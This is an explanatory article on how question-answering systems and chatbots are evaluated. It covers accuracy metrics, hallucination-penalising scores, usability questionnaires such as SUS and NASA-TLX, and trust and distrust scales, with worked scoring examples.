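# Measuring trust, transparency and user experience in question-answering systems

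## Question-answering systems and what accuracy scores leave out

A question-answering system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. The earliest systems covered narrow subjects. BASEBALL, from around 1960, answered questions about American baseball games, and LUNAR, which its developers showed at a lunar science convention in 1971, answered questions about the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. Both used hand-built databases. Most people now use the technology through a chatbot or a search page that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word.

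Developers usually judge a question-answering system by its accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. For some purposes that number is nearly enough. But it doesn't measure whether users were satisfied with the answers, whether they believed the right ones and doubted the wrong ones, or whether they could see where an answer came from. Those things have to be measured separately, and most of the measurements require human participants.

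### Four kinds of system

Question-answering systems get their answers from different sources, which affects what a user can check. An example question is "Who was the first man on the moon?"

An extractive system looks for a passage that probably contains the answer and copies a phrase from it. It might return "Neil Armstrong" or just "Armstrong" from an encyclopaedia paragraph on Apollo 11, depending on the sentence it picks. It can return only words in the passage, and a developer can display the passage next to the phrase with almost no extra work.

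A database system translates the question into a formal query that, roughly, takes the table of moonwalks, finds the row with the earliest date and returns the name in it. This also gives the answer "Neil Armstrong". Errors typically occur in the translation. If the system interprets "on the moon" as "at the moon", it may look up the first lunar orbit and return one of the Apollo 8 crew, an answer that looks just as tidy. The query shows exactly how the system reached its answer, but only to users who can read queries.

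A language model working alone answers from what it learned in training. It might write, "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon, on 20 July 1969," with no passage or table row for the user to open. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages, and the model writes an answer from them and attaches citations. The user might get the same sentence with a link to the encyclopaedia article, and can open the article to check whether it supports the answer, because it may not. Chatbots often mix these last two methods, searching the web for one question and answering the next from the model alone, so users do not always know which kind of answer they have.

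### How evaluators score accuracy

The two simplest scores compare strings of text. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test of more than 100,000 questions, defined both. Exact match gives an answer 1 point if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. The word-overlap score, F1, gives partial credit. Precision P is the number of words the answer shares with the reference, divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall R is the same number divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts.

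Suppose the reference answer is "Neil Armstrong". The answer "Armstrong" fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.67 (P = 1, R = 1/2). "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon" also fails exact match and gets only 0.44, because five of its seven words, not counting articles, are not in the reference. The wrong answer "Louis Armstrong" scores higher, at 0.50.

People do not get full marks under these rules either. When the *SQuAD* team scored one person's answers against those of others, humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because of differences such as one person writing "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Both scores are still in use. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports them for a set that includes questions with no answer in the text, on which a model earns credit only by declining to answer.

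Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, labelled 1,288 answers from eight language models by hand and correlated their labels with the automatic scores (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two always move together, 0 that they are unrelated). The correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. Answers often lost marks for a harmless addition, such as "38 years" when the reference was only the number. On DROP, a test with many numbers, one model's answers scored 34.2% by exact match but 83.3% when another model graded them.

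*CUS-QA* (2025) reports correlations above 0.85 between text-overlap scores and human judgment, which seems to contradict this. But it compared whole systems, and averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random scoring errors on individual ones. Many of the answers were also names, which are hard to rephrase. So word overlap may still rank systems sensibly on short factual questions while being a poor measure of any particular answer's quality.

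For longer answers, evaluators use people or, increasingly, a language model that grades the answer against the question and a reference. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses a model grader with three possible marks: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its instructions, reproduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), allow variant spellings of names and some rounding of numbers. Model graders agree with people fairly well. The best one Ho and colleagues tried had a correlation of 0.85 with their own labels, and the weakest had 0.65. In *ListQA* (2026), which breaks list answers into their elements, a model grader and human graders agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 elements.

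Some of the remaining disagreement is systematic. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists biases that earlier researchers found in model graders, including preferences for long answers, good formatting and answers that express no doubt. The last of these works against transparency, because a system may lose marks for admitting uncertainty that its users would want to know about. The reference answers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the error rate of its own test at about 3%, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little.

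The system an evaluator tests can also differ from the one people use. Evaluators normally send questions to a model through an API, a channel meant for other programs, while users type into a chat window that adds hidden instructions and other layers of software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both channels to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They could not isolate the cause, because providers do not reveal exactly which model produced a given chat response. They also switched off web search where they could, so accuracy in everyday use may differ further.

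### Equal accuracy, unequal use

A system asked who first walked on the moon could answer "Neil Armstrong", or it could answer "Neil Armstrong, commander of Apollo 11, on 20 July 1969" and link to an encyclopaedia article. Both answers are correct and would add the same amount to an accuracy score. The shorter one is enough for a quiz contestant, but a pupil writing an essay would have to ask again for the date and the mission, and someone who half remembers that it was Buzz Aldrin would have to check elsewhere.

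Accuracy scores also hide differences between failures. When answers are marked only right or wrong, "Buzz Aldrin" and "I don't know" both score zero, although the first may mislead the user and the second sends them to another source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models that had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. When they did answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

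Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks grade in this all-or-nothing way, so a guess can only gain points. Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, and so end up selecting for systems that guess. A different scoring rule can change the ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%. On the test's net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not refusals, it comes third (46), behind Gemini 4 Carbon (54) and Claude Opus 5.5 (48).

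Penalizing errors fixes part of the problem, but the two Armstrong answers still get the same score. To distinguish between them, researchers have to watch people use them. Lin, Quan and colleagues did this in *What Makes a Good Answer?* (2003), holding accuracy at 100%. They prepared a system with correct answers from an encyclopaedia and varied only how much text came with each: the exact phrase alone, the phrase with its sentence, with its paragraph, or with the entire document. The participants were 32 students with a strong background in computer science.

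Participants liked the paragraph best and the exact phrase least. They said the sentence added little to the phrase, as "he was born on March 14, 1879" adds little to the date. In one part of the study, they had to answer sets of related questions as quickly as possible, such as the date, place and winner of a Civil War battle. When they saw the whole document, they asked the system fewer than half as many questions as when they saw only the exact phrase, because they found the other answers in the surrounding text. However, they were not reliably faster. At the time, TREC, the annual evaluation of text-retrieval systems, was moving in the opposite direction. It had cut the permitted length of answers in steps until, in 2002, it accepted only exact phrases.

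This is good evidence that people can prefer one correct answer to another, but weaker evidence about anything else. The participants were few and technically minded. More importantly, the system was never wrong, so the study could not show whether the extra text helps people catch errors or only makes them more comfortable.

### Satisfaction, transparency and the several meanings of trust

The preference that Lin and colleagues recorded is close to satisfaction, a user's judgment that the answer or the system met their need. Transparency is how far the system lets users see where an answer came from, how the system reached it and how sure it is. A link to an article helps only with the source, and adding "probably" to an answer helps only with the certainty.

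Trust needs more care, because people use the word for several different things. The most common definition in AI research, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose if the agent fails. By this definition, a patient who asks about the dose of a drug needs to trust the system, but someone who already knows about Armstrong, or who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, does not.

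Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, instead follow an older definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Their main concern is the difference between trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and covers whatever would justify trust in it, such as how often it is right. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's judgment of that property, based on the cues available, and it can be mistaken.

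In another part of their study, Lin and colleagues randomly labelled the source of each answer as "trusted", "biased" or "unknown". Participants accepted nearly 98% of the answers labelled "trusted" and about 90% of the rest. The answers were equally correct under every label, so the labels changed perceived trustworthiness without changing actual trustworthiness. When the label was "biased" or "unknown", participants rejected roughly one correct answer in ten.

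Whether a person accepts or rejects an answer is a matter of reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See note that operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker and colleagues add that a person may trust a system and still do the task alone because a mistake would have serious consequences, and that time pressure can produce behaviour that looks like trust. For example, a student with ten minutes left may copy down an answer that she only half believes.

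Lee and See argue that a person's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it corresponds to what the system can do. They use accidents to show that more trust is not always better. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation failed, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust also does harm, though less dramatically. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. In the o4-mini figures, three out of four definite answers are wrong, so a design that makes users readier to believe them will mostly spread errors.

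Users' trust should also match a system's accuracy on each kind of question, not just its average accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear often in their training text, but do much worse on facts that appear there once, such as an obscure person's birthday. A user with the same middling level of trust for both kinds of question would doubt too many correct answers about capitals and believe too many wrong answers about birthdays.

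### Rating scales, reliability and validity

Researchers cannot observe attitudes such as trust and satisfaction directly, so they mostly ask people about them. On a rating scale, respondents read a statement, called an item, such as "I am confident in the AI", and pick a number, often from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "extremely". The score is normally the mean rating across several items, because answers to a single item depend too much on its wording.

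Reliability is the consistency of those scores. Researchers may ask the same people twice, or check whether the items agree with one another. The usual index of such agreement is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is close to 0. Scharowski and colleagues count values above 0.80 as good.

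Validity is whether the items measure what their designers intended, and a high alpha does not establish it. Ten items about how pleasant a chatbot sounds could be almost perfectly consistent and have nothing to do with trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested a widely used 12-item trust scale by checking whether its items group together as theory predicts, and whether its scores correlate more strongly with related measures than with distant ones. They also showed people recordings of a chatbot that either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, because scores on a valid scale should differ between the two. A scale may not stay valid after its wording is changed, but researchers often take one written for other machinery, replace "the system" with "the AI", and rarely test the altered version again.

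Researchers can also record what people do instead of asking them. A common measure is the switch ratio, which is how often participants who have already answered a question change to the system's answer after seeing it. This measures reliance, and Scharowski and colleagues insist that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust. Self-reports also have a weakness, since they may not match what people do. Participants in a study by Lin and colleagues told interviewers that they "didn't care all that much" where an answer came from, but their clicks showed that they read less before accepting or rejecting an answer labeled "trusted".

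| What to measure | What it is | Usual instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Properties of the system that would justify trust | Accuracy, error and refusal rates on test questions; checks of cited sources |
| Perceived trustworthiness | The user's judgment of those properties | Ratings of competence; users' estimates of how often the system is right |
| Trust and distrust | Attitudes of the user | Questionnaires with several items; interviews |
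| Reliance | The user's behaviour | Records of right and wrong answers accepted or rejected; switch ratios |
| Transparency | What the system lets users see of an answer's source, method and certainty | Checks of citations and explanations; tests of what users understood from them |
| Satisfaction | The user's judgment that the system met their need | Questionnaires; ratings given beside an answer; usage data |

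## Measuring satisfaction, ease of use and effort with questionnaires

Most of the questionnaires that researchers use to measure satisfaction with question-answering systems come from usability research and are older than today's chatbots. The standard definition of usability has three parts: whether people achieve their goals with a product (effectiveness), how much time and effort this takes (efficiency), and how they feel about the product (satisfaction). A questionnaire records only users' opinions on these points. Users can badly misjudge how effective a question-answering system is, because they usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

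### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 at Digital Equipment Corporation to evaluate office systems. After using a product, respondents rate ten statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". The researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer and subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, so every statement contributes between 0 and 4 points. The score is the sum of these points multiplied by 2.5.

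Suppose a user answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2. The odd items contribute 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 16 points and the even items 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16. The total is 32, and 32 × 2.5 = 80. A researcher who forgot to reverse the even items would get 50 from the same answers. *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement* (Swacha, Radliński and colleagues, 2025) mentions this mistake as one reason for a newer version in which all ten statements are favourable. Respondents make a similar mistake when they miss that a statement is negative. Scores from the two versions are comparable.

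Researchers interpret a mean score on the System Usability Scale (SUS) by comparing it with published norms. On one widely used grading curve, 51.6 or less is an F, 65.0 to 71.0 is a C, and 80 is an A−. Another set of norms matches scores to adjectives, in which "OK" corresponds to a mean of 50.9, "good" to 71.4 and "excellent" to 85.5. A respondent who picks the neutral 3 for every item produces a score of 50, which looks average but is poor compared with the scores of real products. Scores range from 0 to 100 but are not percentages, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of users were satisfied, that users completed 80% of their tasks, or that the product beats 80% of others.

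Swacha and colleagues gave the all-favourable version to students in Poland, Portugal and Germany, most of them in computer science. ChatGPT scored 75.67 from 231 usable responses, a B on the curve. They also list seven earlier studies of ChatGPT, with scores from 64.5 to 87.5. In the two studies that concerned clinical questions, ChatGPT scored 64.5 among 194 users in Saudi Arabia and 83.4 among 40 users in Germany. This gap could have several causes, since the country, the users and the tasks all differed.

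The 87.5 came from only ten people. When Swacha and colleagues drew random groups of ten from their own data, the group's mean typically differed from the full sample's by about 4 points, compared with 1.3 points for groups of 100. They also found that scores depended on how often respondents used ChatGPT and how well they knew it, so a familiar system may score higher than a new one simply because people know it. Differences of a few points between small groups therefore mean little. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study of a mindfulness tool with 45 participants, three versions averaged 69.5, 73.4 and 76.7, but the standard deviations within each group were 12.5 to 14.1. The researchers took the results as preliminary support for the tool's usability, not as evidence that it works clinically.

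### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it in the 1980s to study pilots. People rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Higher numbers mean a heavier load, so the performance scale, confusingly, has "good" at the low end.

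In the original procedure, people also go through all 15 pairs of the six factors and choose the more relevant one in each pair. The number of times they choose a factor is its weight, and

workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15.

Suppose a student researching an essay with a chatbot rates the six factors, in the order above, 70, 5, 40, 30, 60 and 50, and her weights are 5, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Her workload is 800 / 15, or about 53. The plain average of her ratings is lower, at 42.5, because it counts physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, as much as each of the other factors.

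Many researchers use the plain average anyway. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call it the recommended method because earlier work found that the weights made little difference. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports that the weighting step takes time and frustrates participants but adds a personal dimension to the data.

NASA-TLX scores are hard to interpret on their own. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and two samples in which people who only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also warn that a score of 80 does not represent a third more workload than 60, because ratings do not rise linearly with load. In their own experiment, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with another workload questionnaire or was sensitive to the differences that interface researchers care about.

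It is still a reasonable choice when effort is the main question, particularly if the researcher reports the six ratings separately. But low effort is not always a good sign in question answering, because a user who opens three sources to check an answer works harder than one who accepts it without checking.

### Questionnaires about parts of a system

SUS gives a single number and doesn't show what people disliked. The Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction (QUIS), which a group at the University of Maryland developed in 1987, covers an interface part by part. Respondents give their overall reaction and then rate the screen, the terminology and system information, how easy the system is to learn, and its capabilities. The original scale had ten points; later versions use 1 to 9 with a "not applicable" option. Researchers can average the ratings within each part to see which parts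 are weak. Early versions had about 90 questions, but researchers can now leave out sections.

Several optional sections, such as those on manuals and software installation, have little to do with a chatbot, and none covers citations or the quality of a written answer. In a 2009 monograph on evaluating search systems with users, Kelly argues that most standard usability questionnaires contain many items that make no sense for search, and that the rest are too general to be informative.

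Borsci, Malizia and colleagues developed a 15-item questionnaire for chatbots, the Chatbot Usability Scale. A later version, the BUS-11, has 11 items. *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale* tested the original structure in several languages. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 whether, for example, the chatbot was easy to find, kept track of the context, gave only the information they needed and responded quickly.

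In *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, Piao (2026) tested a Chinese translation of the BUS-11 on ten chatbots, including general-purpose ones built on language models, such as Kimi and Doubao. For each assigned chatbot, participants did a set task, such as interpreting a hepatitis B test, and filled in the questionnaire immediately afterwards. The study yielded 438 usable evaluations from 214 people. Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, and nine of the items fell into three groups: access, the quality of the interaction and the quality of the information. Privacy and waiting time have only one item each, so their reliability is unknown. The evidence for validity is weaker, as Piao did not compare the scores with those of another usability questionnaire. Piao also did not test the same people twice, and 93% of the participants had a university degree.

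The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) is an alternative with 16 items, half of them negative, and is scored from 0 to 100. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) reports a benchmark mean of 68 from earlier validation studies.

| Instrument | What people rate | Score | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUS | Ease of using the whole system (10 items) | 0–100 | To compare a system with published norms |
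| NASA-TLX | Demands of one task (6 ratings) | 0–100, higher is worse | To compare the effort of tasks or designs |
| QUIS | Separate parts of an interface | Mean for each part | To find out which part needs work |
| BUS-11 | Access, conversation, information, privacy, speed (11 items) | Mean from 1 to 5 | To compare chatbots in some detail |
| CUQ | Personality, welcome, navigation, understanding, error handling (16 items) | 0–100 | To get one score for a chatbot |

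### A two-week test with intelligence analysts

In *Questionnaires for eliciting evaluation data from users of interactive question answering systems*, Kelly, Kantor and colleagues (2009) compared three questionnaires by using them on the same four systems. The three were the NASA-TLX and two they wrote for the application, a Task Questionnaire and a System Questionnaire.

*User-Centered Evaluation of Interactive Question Answering Systems* (Kelly, Kantor and colleagues, 2006) describes the set-up. Over two weeks, intelligence analysts serving as US naval reservists wrote reports on eight scenarios about chemical and biological weapons. They used three question-answering systems and a Google system as a baseline, spending two days and two scenarios on each. The researchers varied the order so that no system always came first or last. After each report, the analysts completed the NASA-TLX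 and answered 15 questions about preparing it with that system. After two days with a system, they answered 33 questions about it as a whole. Eight analysts joined the workshop, and the 2009 analysis covers seven.

All three questionnaires distinguished between the systems, and the Task Questionnaire was the most sensitive. In the monograph, Kelly is less positive about the NASA-TLX, writing that it gave a good indication of mental effort for individual question-answering systems but was hard to use for comparing them, because its designers meant it to distinguish between tasks.

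Seven analysts are enough to support some of these conclusions. Each analyst rated all four systems, so one who always gave high marks would raise every system's score without distorting the comparison. The analysts were also intended users of the systems. But seven analysts and eight scenarios give at most 56 responses about tasks, or 14 per system, and 28 about whole systems, or seven per system. The Task Questionnaire may have looked more sensitive partly because it had twice as many responses. For the 33-item questionnaire, 28 responses are far too few to check whether its items group together as intended.

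The study had other weaknesses. The analysts were the first eight people to answer an email, and some grew tired of completing the same forms eight times. Each system's developers trained the analysts to use it, and their methods differed, so the ratings partly reflect the training. The study gives good reason to ask about each task in a comparison of this kind, but it cannot provide norms, and it offers little evidence about members of the public who ask a chatbot short questions.

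The analysts also graded one another's reports on criteria such as coverage and organisation. Kelly and colleagues found this a sensitive and reliable addition to the questionnaires, since the analysts were judging the work they had produced with a system and not only their experience of producing it. The grading took about 8% of their time.

### Choosing what to rate and how specifically

Ratings of single answers show exactly what displeased people, but every request for a rating interrupts them. Kelly and colleagues kept a small window with smile and frown buttons on the analysts' screens throughout, and concluded that it did not work well. (Thumbs-up buttons in public chatbots are a version of the same idea.)

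Asking one question after each task is a practical compromise, because a single item is less reliable than a full questionnaire but short enough to repeat. Sauro and Dumas (2009) describe an earlier comparison of four one-question formats in which the ratings from all four correlated with the time people took and with their SUS scores at the end.

Norms exist only for ratings of a whole system, but these ratings depend on what people happened to ask. Some of Piao's participants said that their judgment varied with the task and the type of chatbot. A rating from someone who asked ten questions about capital cities reveals little about how the system handles obscure birthdays. It therefore makes sense to give everyone the same tasks, ask one rating question after each, and use SUS or a chatbot scale at the end.

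The choice between a general questionnaire and a specific one depends on which systems are being compared. *Talk2X* (2025) compared a group using a website's chatbot with a group using the ordinary website. Both groups completed UMUX-Lite, a two-item questionnaire on whether a system meets users' needs and is easy to use. The chatbot group also answered the five items from the Chatbot Usability Scale that applied. Only the UMUX-Lite scores could be compared between groups, but the other items added detail about the chatbot.

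*Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* combines a standard questionnaire, the CUQ, with eight new items about the diagrams that the copilot produced, which no standard questionnaire covers. Such items can be the most informative part of a study, but they have no norms and usually no validation. Results are also hard to combine when studies use different standard questionnaires. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of how researchers measure the experience of using ChatGPT, found more than ten validated instruments in use, from SUS to scales for attitudes towards robots.

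### High ratings and wrong answers

People tend to use the upper end of a rating scale when they evaluate systems. Kelly rejects the argument that this is harmless as long as the ratings still show which of several systems people prefer, because it leaves the larger question of whether the questionnaire is valid and reliable unanswered, and because it does not apply when researchers evaluate only one system.

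Recent surveys of chatbot users find only small differences:

- In March 2026, all six platforms in ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026), a US customer-satisfaction index, scored between 71 and 76 out of 100.
- Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users and could not statistically separate the satisfaction ratings of the top three platforms.
- MeasuringU's *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)* (2025) found no significant difference in how likely users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were to recommend them.
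- Scott, in *You finally have a yardstick for AI chat*, reports that a larger survey by the same firm in May 2026, with 420 users and Grok added, put the four products within 3.1 SUS points of one another.

The products may be about equally pleasant to use. But people who disliked one have often stopped using it, and surveys of current users miss them.

None of the ten SUS statements asks whether an answer was correct. A user who asks who first walked on the moon and immediately gets the clear, confident and wrong answer "Buzz Aldrin" could honestly give the responses in the worked example, and the system would score 80. The BUS-11 does have an item on accuracy, "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate", but it measures only what users believe. Users who don't know the correct answer have to judge accuracy by something else, and may well go by how well the response is written. Müller,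 Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite research in which people took superficial features of an answer, such as wording that echoed their own, as signs that it was faithful to its source. Piao found that people who thought a conversation went smoothly also tended to rate the information highly. The smoothness could have influenced their ratings of the information, although better chatbots may also be better at both.

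Müller and colleagues developed their scale to measure such beliefs directly. Its five pairs of items cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction, and give a score from −1 to 1. In 386 evaluations by 193 people, Cronbach's alpha was 0.87. Participants gave higher ratings for factual accuracy (0.34) than for verifiable sources (0.18) or freedom from deceptive presentation (0.09). A developer can use these scores to see what users doubt. But the researchers did not check whether the answers were true, so a high score could equally come from a system whose mistakes are hard to notice.

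## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI rely on questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions that researchers had written themselves.

Researchers use trust questionnaires to compare designs and to explain why users accept some answers and ignore others. For both purposes, the items must measure trust rather than a similar concept, and the scores should relate to what users do.

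### The 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust scale, which they designed for automated systems in general. It goes by several names, including the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Trust in Automation Scale. They identified groups of words that people link to trust in machines and wrote 12 items based on them. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7. Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

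In the original research, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. On that view, a researcher should reverse the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 items. Some researchers do this, but others report separate scores for trust and distrust, so the results of two studies that use the same scale may not be comparable.

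Scharowski and colleagues tested which method is right for AI. Their 1,485 US participants each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and completed the scale after each. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot got simple facts wrong, and the failing vehicle approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, a method for testing which items belong together. The analyst proposes a grouping, estimates the correlations it would produce between items, and compares these with the correlations in the data. A "factor" is the underlying attitude that the items in a group are supposed to reflect. Several indices summarise how well the proposed model fits the data. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the predicted and actual correlations. RMSEA also measures misfit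 but adjusts for the model's complexity. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated.

| Index | Threshold for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A single-factor model fails all three fit indices. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fits much better but still misses the RMSEA threshold by a wide margin, so the scale has problems even when researchers score it in two parts. The item "I am familiar with the system" is only loosely related to the other six trust items. Otherwise, the items within each part are consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. The two scores correlate at −0.70, which is strong but far from −0.95.

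The scores also differed between good and bad systems. The accurate chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the inaccurate one averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. This was an easy test because anyone can see that 50 is not bigger than 5,000, whereas most wrong answers that worry developers are plausible. The participants also only watched videos of the chatbots and had nothing to lose. They rated the risk in the accurate chatbot's video at 8 out of 100, and by Lee and See's definition there can be little trust where there is little risk.

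### What a merged score hides

If T is a person's mean rating on the seven trust items and D the mean on the five distrust items, the merged score is

(7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12.

Suppose one user has a trust score of 5 and a distrust score of 5. The merged score is (35 + 15) / 12, or 4.17. Another user with a trust score of 4 and a distrust score of 3.6 has the same merged score, (28 + 22) / 12.

These two users could be very different. The first may use a chatbot every day, rely on it to explain grammar, and have caught it inventing references. Scharowski and colleagues give a similar example of someone who has good reason to trust a chatbot with poems and distrust it with scientific literature. The second user may have tried it twice and formed no firm opinion. Fixing the references or warning users about them could help the first user but would do little for the second.

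Merged scores also misrepresent new users. Someone who has no grounds for trust or distrust might answer 2 to every item. Their merged score is then 3.67, slightly below the midpoint of 4, which looks like mild distrust but reflects a lack of experience.

Merging trust and distrust into one score does little harm when they move in opposite directions. Using the averages above, the accurate chatbot would score about 5.0 and the inaccurate one about 2.5, so the conclusion would be the same. Merging hides what changed when both scores rise or fall together, or when only one changes. For example, a warning about errors could make users more wary without making them less confident in the answers they accept.

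### Are trust and distrust one attitude or two?

The argument that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes comes partly from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that both help people cope with uncertainty, but in different ways. A person who trusts puts bad outcomes out of mind and takes the risk, whereas a person who distrusts dwells on them and takes precautions. Luhmann also associated distrust with stronger and more negative emotions.

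Scharowski and colleagues found some support for treating trust and distrust as separate when they asked participants about their feelings during the videos. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. For negative feelings, the correlations were −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply low trust, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size.

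The main objection to treating trust and distrust as separate factors is that all the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones. People respond somewhat differently to negative statements, and some misread them, so the wording alone can produce a second factor, as researchers have found in usability scales. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that there is a theoretical reason to separate trust and distrust, whereas there was none for the factors in the usability scales.

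That is a fair reason to take the distinction seriously, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation, because wording and attitude always vary together within this scale. The evidence about feelings has a similar weakness, since people who readily agree with negative words may do so in both questionnaires.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found the same two groups of items in one sample of 270 people and confirmed them in another. It still averaged all 12 items, on the grounds that alpha for the full scale was 0.94 and the second factor might be a product of the reversed items. The high alpha is weak support for this choice, because two groups of items that correlate strongly with each other also produce a high alpha.

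Researchers who report separate scores for trust and distrust do not have to decide whether the two are really one attitude. If they are, the scores will agree. Readers can combine the two scores themselves, but they cannot recover them from a merged score. Few studies report both. Scharowski and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured and reported distrust.

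### A scale for health advice

Jian and colleagues wrote their items for any automated system, so some fit question answering poorly. For example, someone who has just asked a chatbot about a rash may have no idea whether it "behaves in an underhanded manner". *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale developed specifically for members of the public deciding whether to follow a particular piece of health advice from an AI.

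The researchers defined trust as a willingness to follow the advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as a protective stance because one expects it to do harm. They gave these definitions to a language model, GPT-4.1, which wrote 60 items. Software then removed items that were too similar or did not group consistently, leaving 28. Ten experts rated the relevance of each, and the researchers kept the ten items that at least nine experts considered relevant. This review was necessary because it eliminated 18 items that had passed the automatic checks. Finally, 30 members of the public checked that the remaining items were clear.

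Five of the final items measure trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice". The other five measure distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5.

To test the scale, 385 adults in the UK each read one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then read advice from a language model, chose again, and completed the new scale and several older ones. Alpha was above 0.9 for both halves of the new scale. Two factors again fitted better than one, although their correlation was −0.84.

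The more important question is whether the scores were related to what people did. Only the 146 participants who had initially disagreed with the AI could change their minds towards its advice. The last column below is the square of the correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in behaviour is associated with variation in the score.

| Score | Correlation with changing to the AI's advice | 95% interval | Variation explained |
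|---|---|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 12% |
| New scale, distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 | 4% |
| Scale of Jian and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 6% |
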